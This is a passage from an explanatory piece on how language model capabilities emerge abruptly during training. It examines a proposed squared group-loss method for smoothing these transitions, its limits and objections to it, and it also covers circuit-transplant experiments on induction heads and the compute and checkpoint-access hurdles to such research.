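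A proposal on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, goes further and would change the weight of every skill throughout training. Its aim is to stop dangerous abilities from appearing without warning. Developers would sort training examples into groups by the ability they exercise, such as arithmetic or reading a data format, and minimise

L = Σ ℓ_g²

where ℓ_g is the average loss in group g. Squaring makes the model work hardest on whatever it does worst. A group with a loss of 3 nats gets six times the weight of a group with a loss of 0.5, so the model has little reason to perfect its poetry while it still can't multiply.

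Sorting the examples by hand would require developers to foresee the abilities they are worried about. The proposal is therefore to group examples whose gradients point in similar directions, much as Michaud and colleagues did in their search for quanta. The groups would change as the model learned, and nobody knows how many there should be.

Even with perfect groups, the method might not remove sudden starts. In Saxe and colleagues' equation, the learned part u of a skill with strength 1 grows at the rate 2u(1 − u). Squaring the group's loss multiplies that rate by (1 − u)², which is close to 1 while u is small. The skill would therefore take 2.5 units of time instead of 2.4 to grow from 0.001 to 0.1, so the plateau would remain. Growing from 0.1 to 0.9 would take 31 units instead of 2.2. Developers would have more time between the first signs of a skill and its mastery, but hardly any more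 warning before it started.

The method is meant to smooth out many small jumps, but it could also bring them together into a larger one. Models normally learn rare skills later, partly because they train on them less, and averaging within groups removes that difference. In Nam and colleagues' equations, skills that are equally frequent and equally strong arrive at the same time.

One commenter objected that regrouping the data changes what a model learns as well as when it learns it. The commenter cited experiments by Stephanie Chan and colleagues in which models learned to use examples from their context only when the training data had certain properties, such as many rare classes and items that appeared in bursts. Models could combine this ability with knowledge stored in their weights when a few classes were very common and most were rare, as words are in ordinary language. Evening out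 the groups might therefore produce a model that can't learn from its prompt at all. Worse, further training on ordinary data might quickly restore the missing ability, so a developer could release a model that seemed safe and someone else could then train it to be more capable.

The proposer accepted that the method would be brittle and might reduce performance too much. The objection also applies to using the grouped loss as an experiment. If B appears late after a developer has reweighted a hundred groups, the developer can't tell which change delayed it. Changing one group at a time, with a control, would be slower but much easier to interpret.

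### Finding the missing part

The remaining test examines what happens within a transition. Baherwani and colleagues restored much of a missing skill by putting attention patterns from a later checkpoint into the preceding one. A more thorough version supplies one part from the start of training and lets the model learn the rest. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes one way to do this, which is to train a reference model, then restart training from the same initial weights while supplying the reference model's attention patterns.

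*What needs to go right for an induction head?* supplied separate steps of the induction circuit to a two-layer network as it learned to match images with labels. With nothing supplied, the transition took about 200,000 training iterations. When the researchers supplied the first layer's computation, it took about 75,000. When they supplied everything except the final copying step, the loss fell smoothly without a plateau. They concluded that three parts, each able to improve smoothly by itself, together produce one sudden transition.

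Further experiments identified which part was delaying the rest. More image classes made matching harder to learn, and more labels made copying harder. Either change delayed the whole transition. So a single jump in the loss can come from a model learning several parts concurrently, and the slowest part can determine when the jump happens.

Capabilities can emerge in sequence when later ones build on an earlier circuit. In a small transformer described in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), an induction head appeared abruptly after 450 passes through the data. Another head soon reused it to find the next item in a chain. The last head appeared much later, possibly because it had to modify the existing circuit more. Supplying the first head from the start of training would show whether its absence had delayed the others.

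A failed transplant can be misleading, because the rest of the model may not yet be able to use the transplanted part. A part that helps a mature model may even hurt a young one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tested whether models could give an end year later than a start year. In three models, the researchers replaced the internal record of the start year with one from a prompt about a different year. This raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32 at step 1,000 but lowered it by about 0.7 in the mature models, so the record of the correct year hurt performance early in training and helped it later.

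### Cost, secrecy and the missing list of skills

Repeating the training run with different random seeds is the requirement that takes the most compute. Ten runs like Şahin and colleagues' billion-parameter model would take about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, a fortieth of what the largest Delphi model needed. Ten runs of that Delphi model would take 10²⁴. Researchers could use less compute by starting several branches from one checkpoint partway through a run, but the branches would share their early history and probably vary less than independent runs.

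Large developers also don't usually publish the intermediate checkpoints of their best models, so outsiders work with open families such as Pythia and OLMo. They can't tell whether the same patterns hold in the models that worry people most. A developer could help by publishing its model's losses on a fixed set of test tokens every hundred training steps, which wouldn't require releasing any weights.

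There is no agreed list of skills, so the number of transitions under way at once isn't well defined. Researchers can't derive such a list from timing in a single run, but they could group tokens by when predictions of them improve in one run, then check those groups in other runs. If predictions for tokens in the same group improve at different times in the other runs, those tokens probably don't belong to a single skill.
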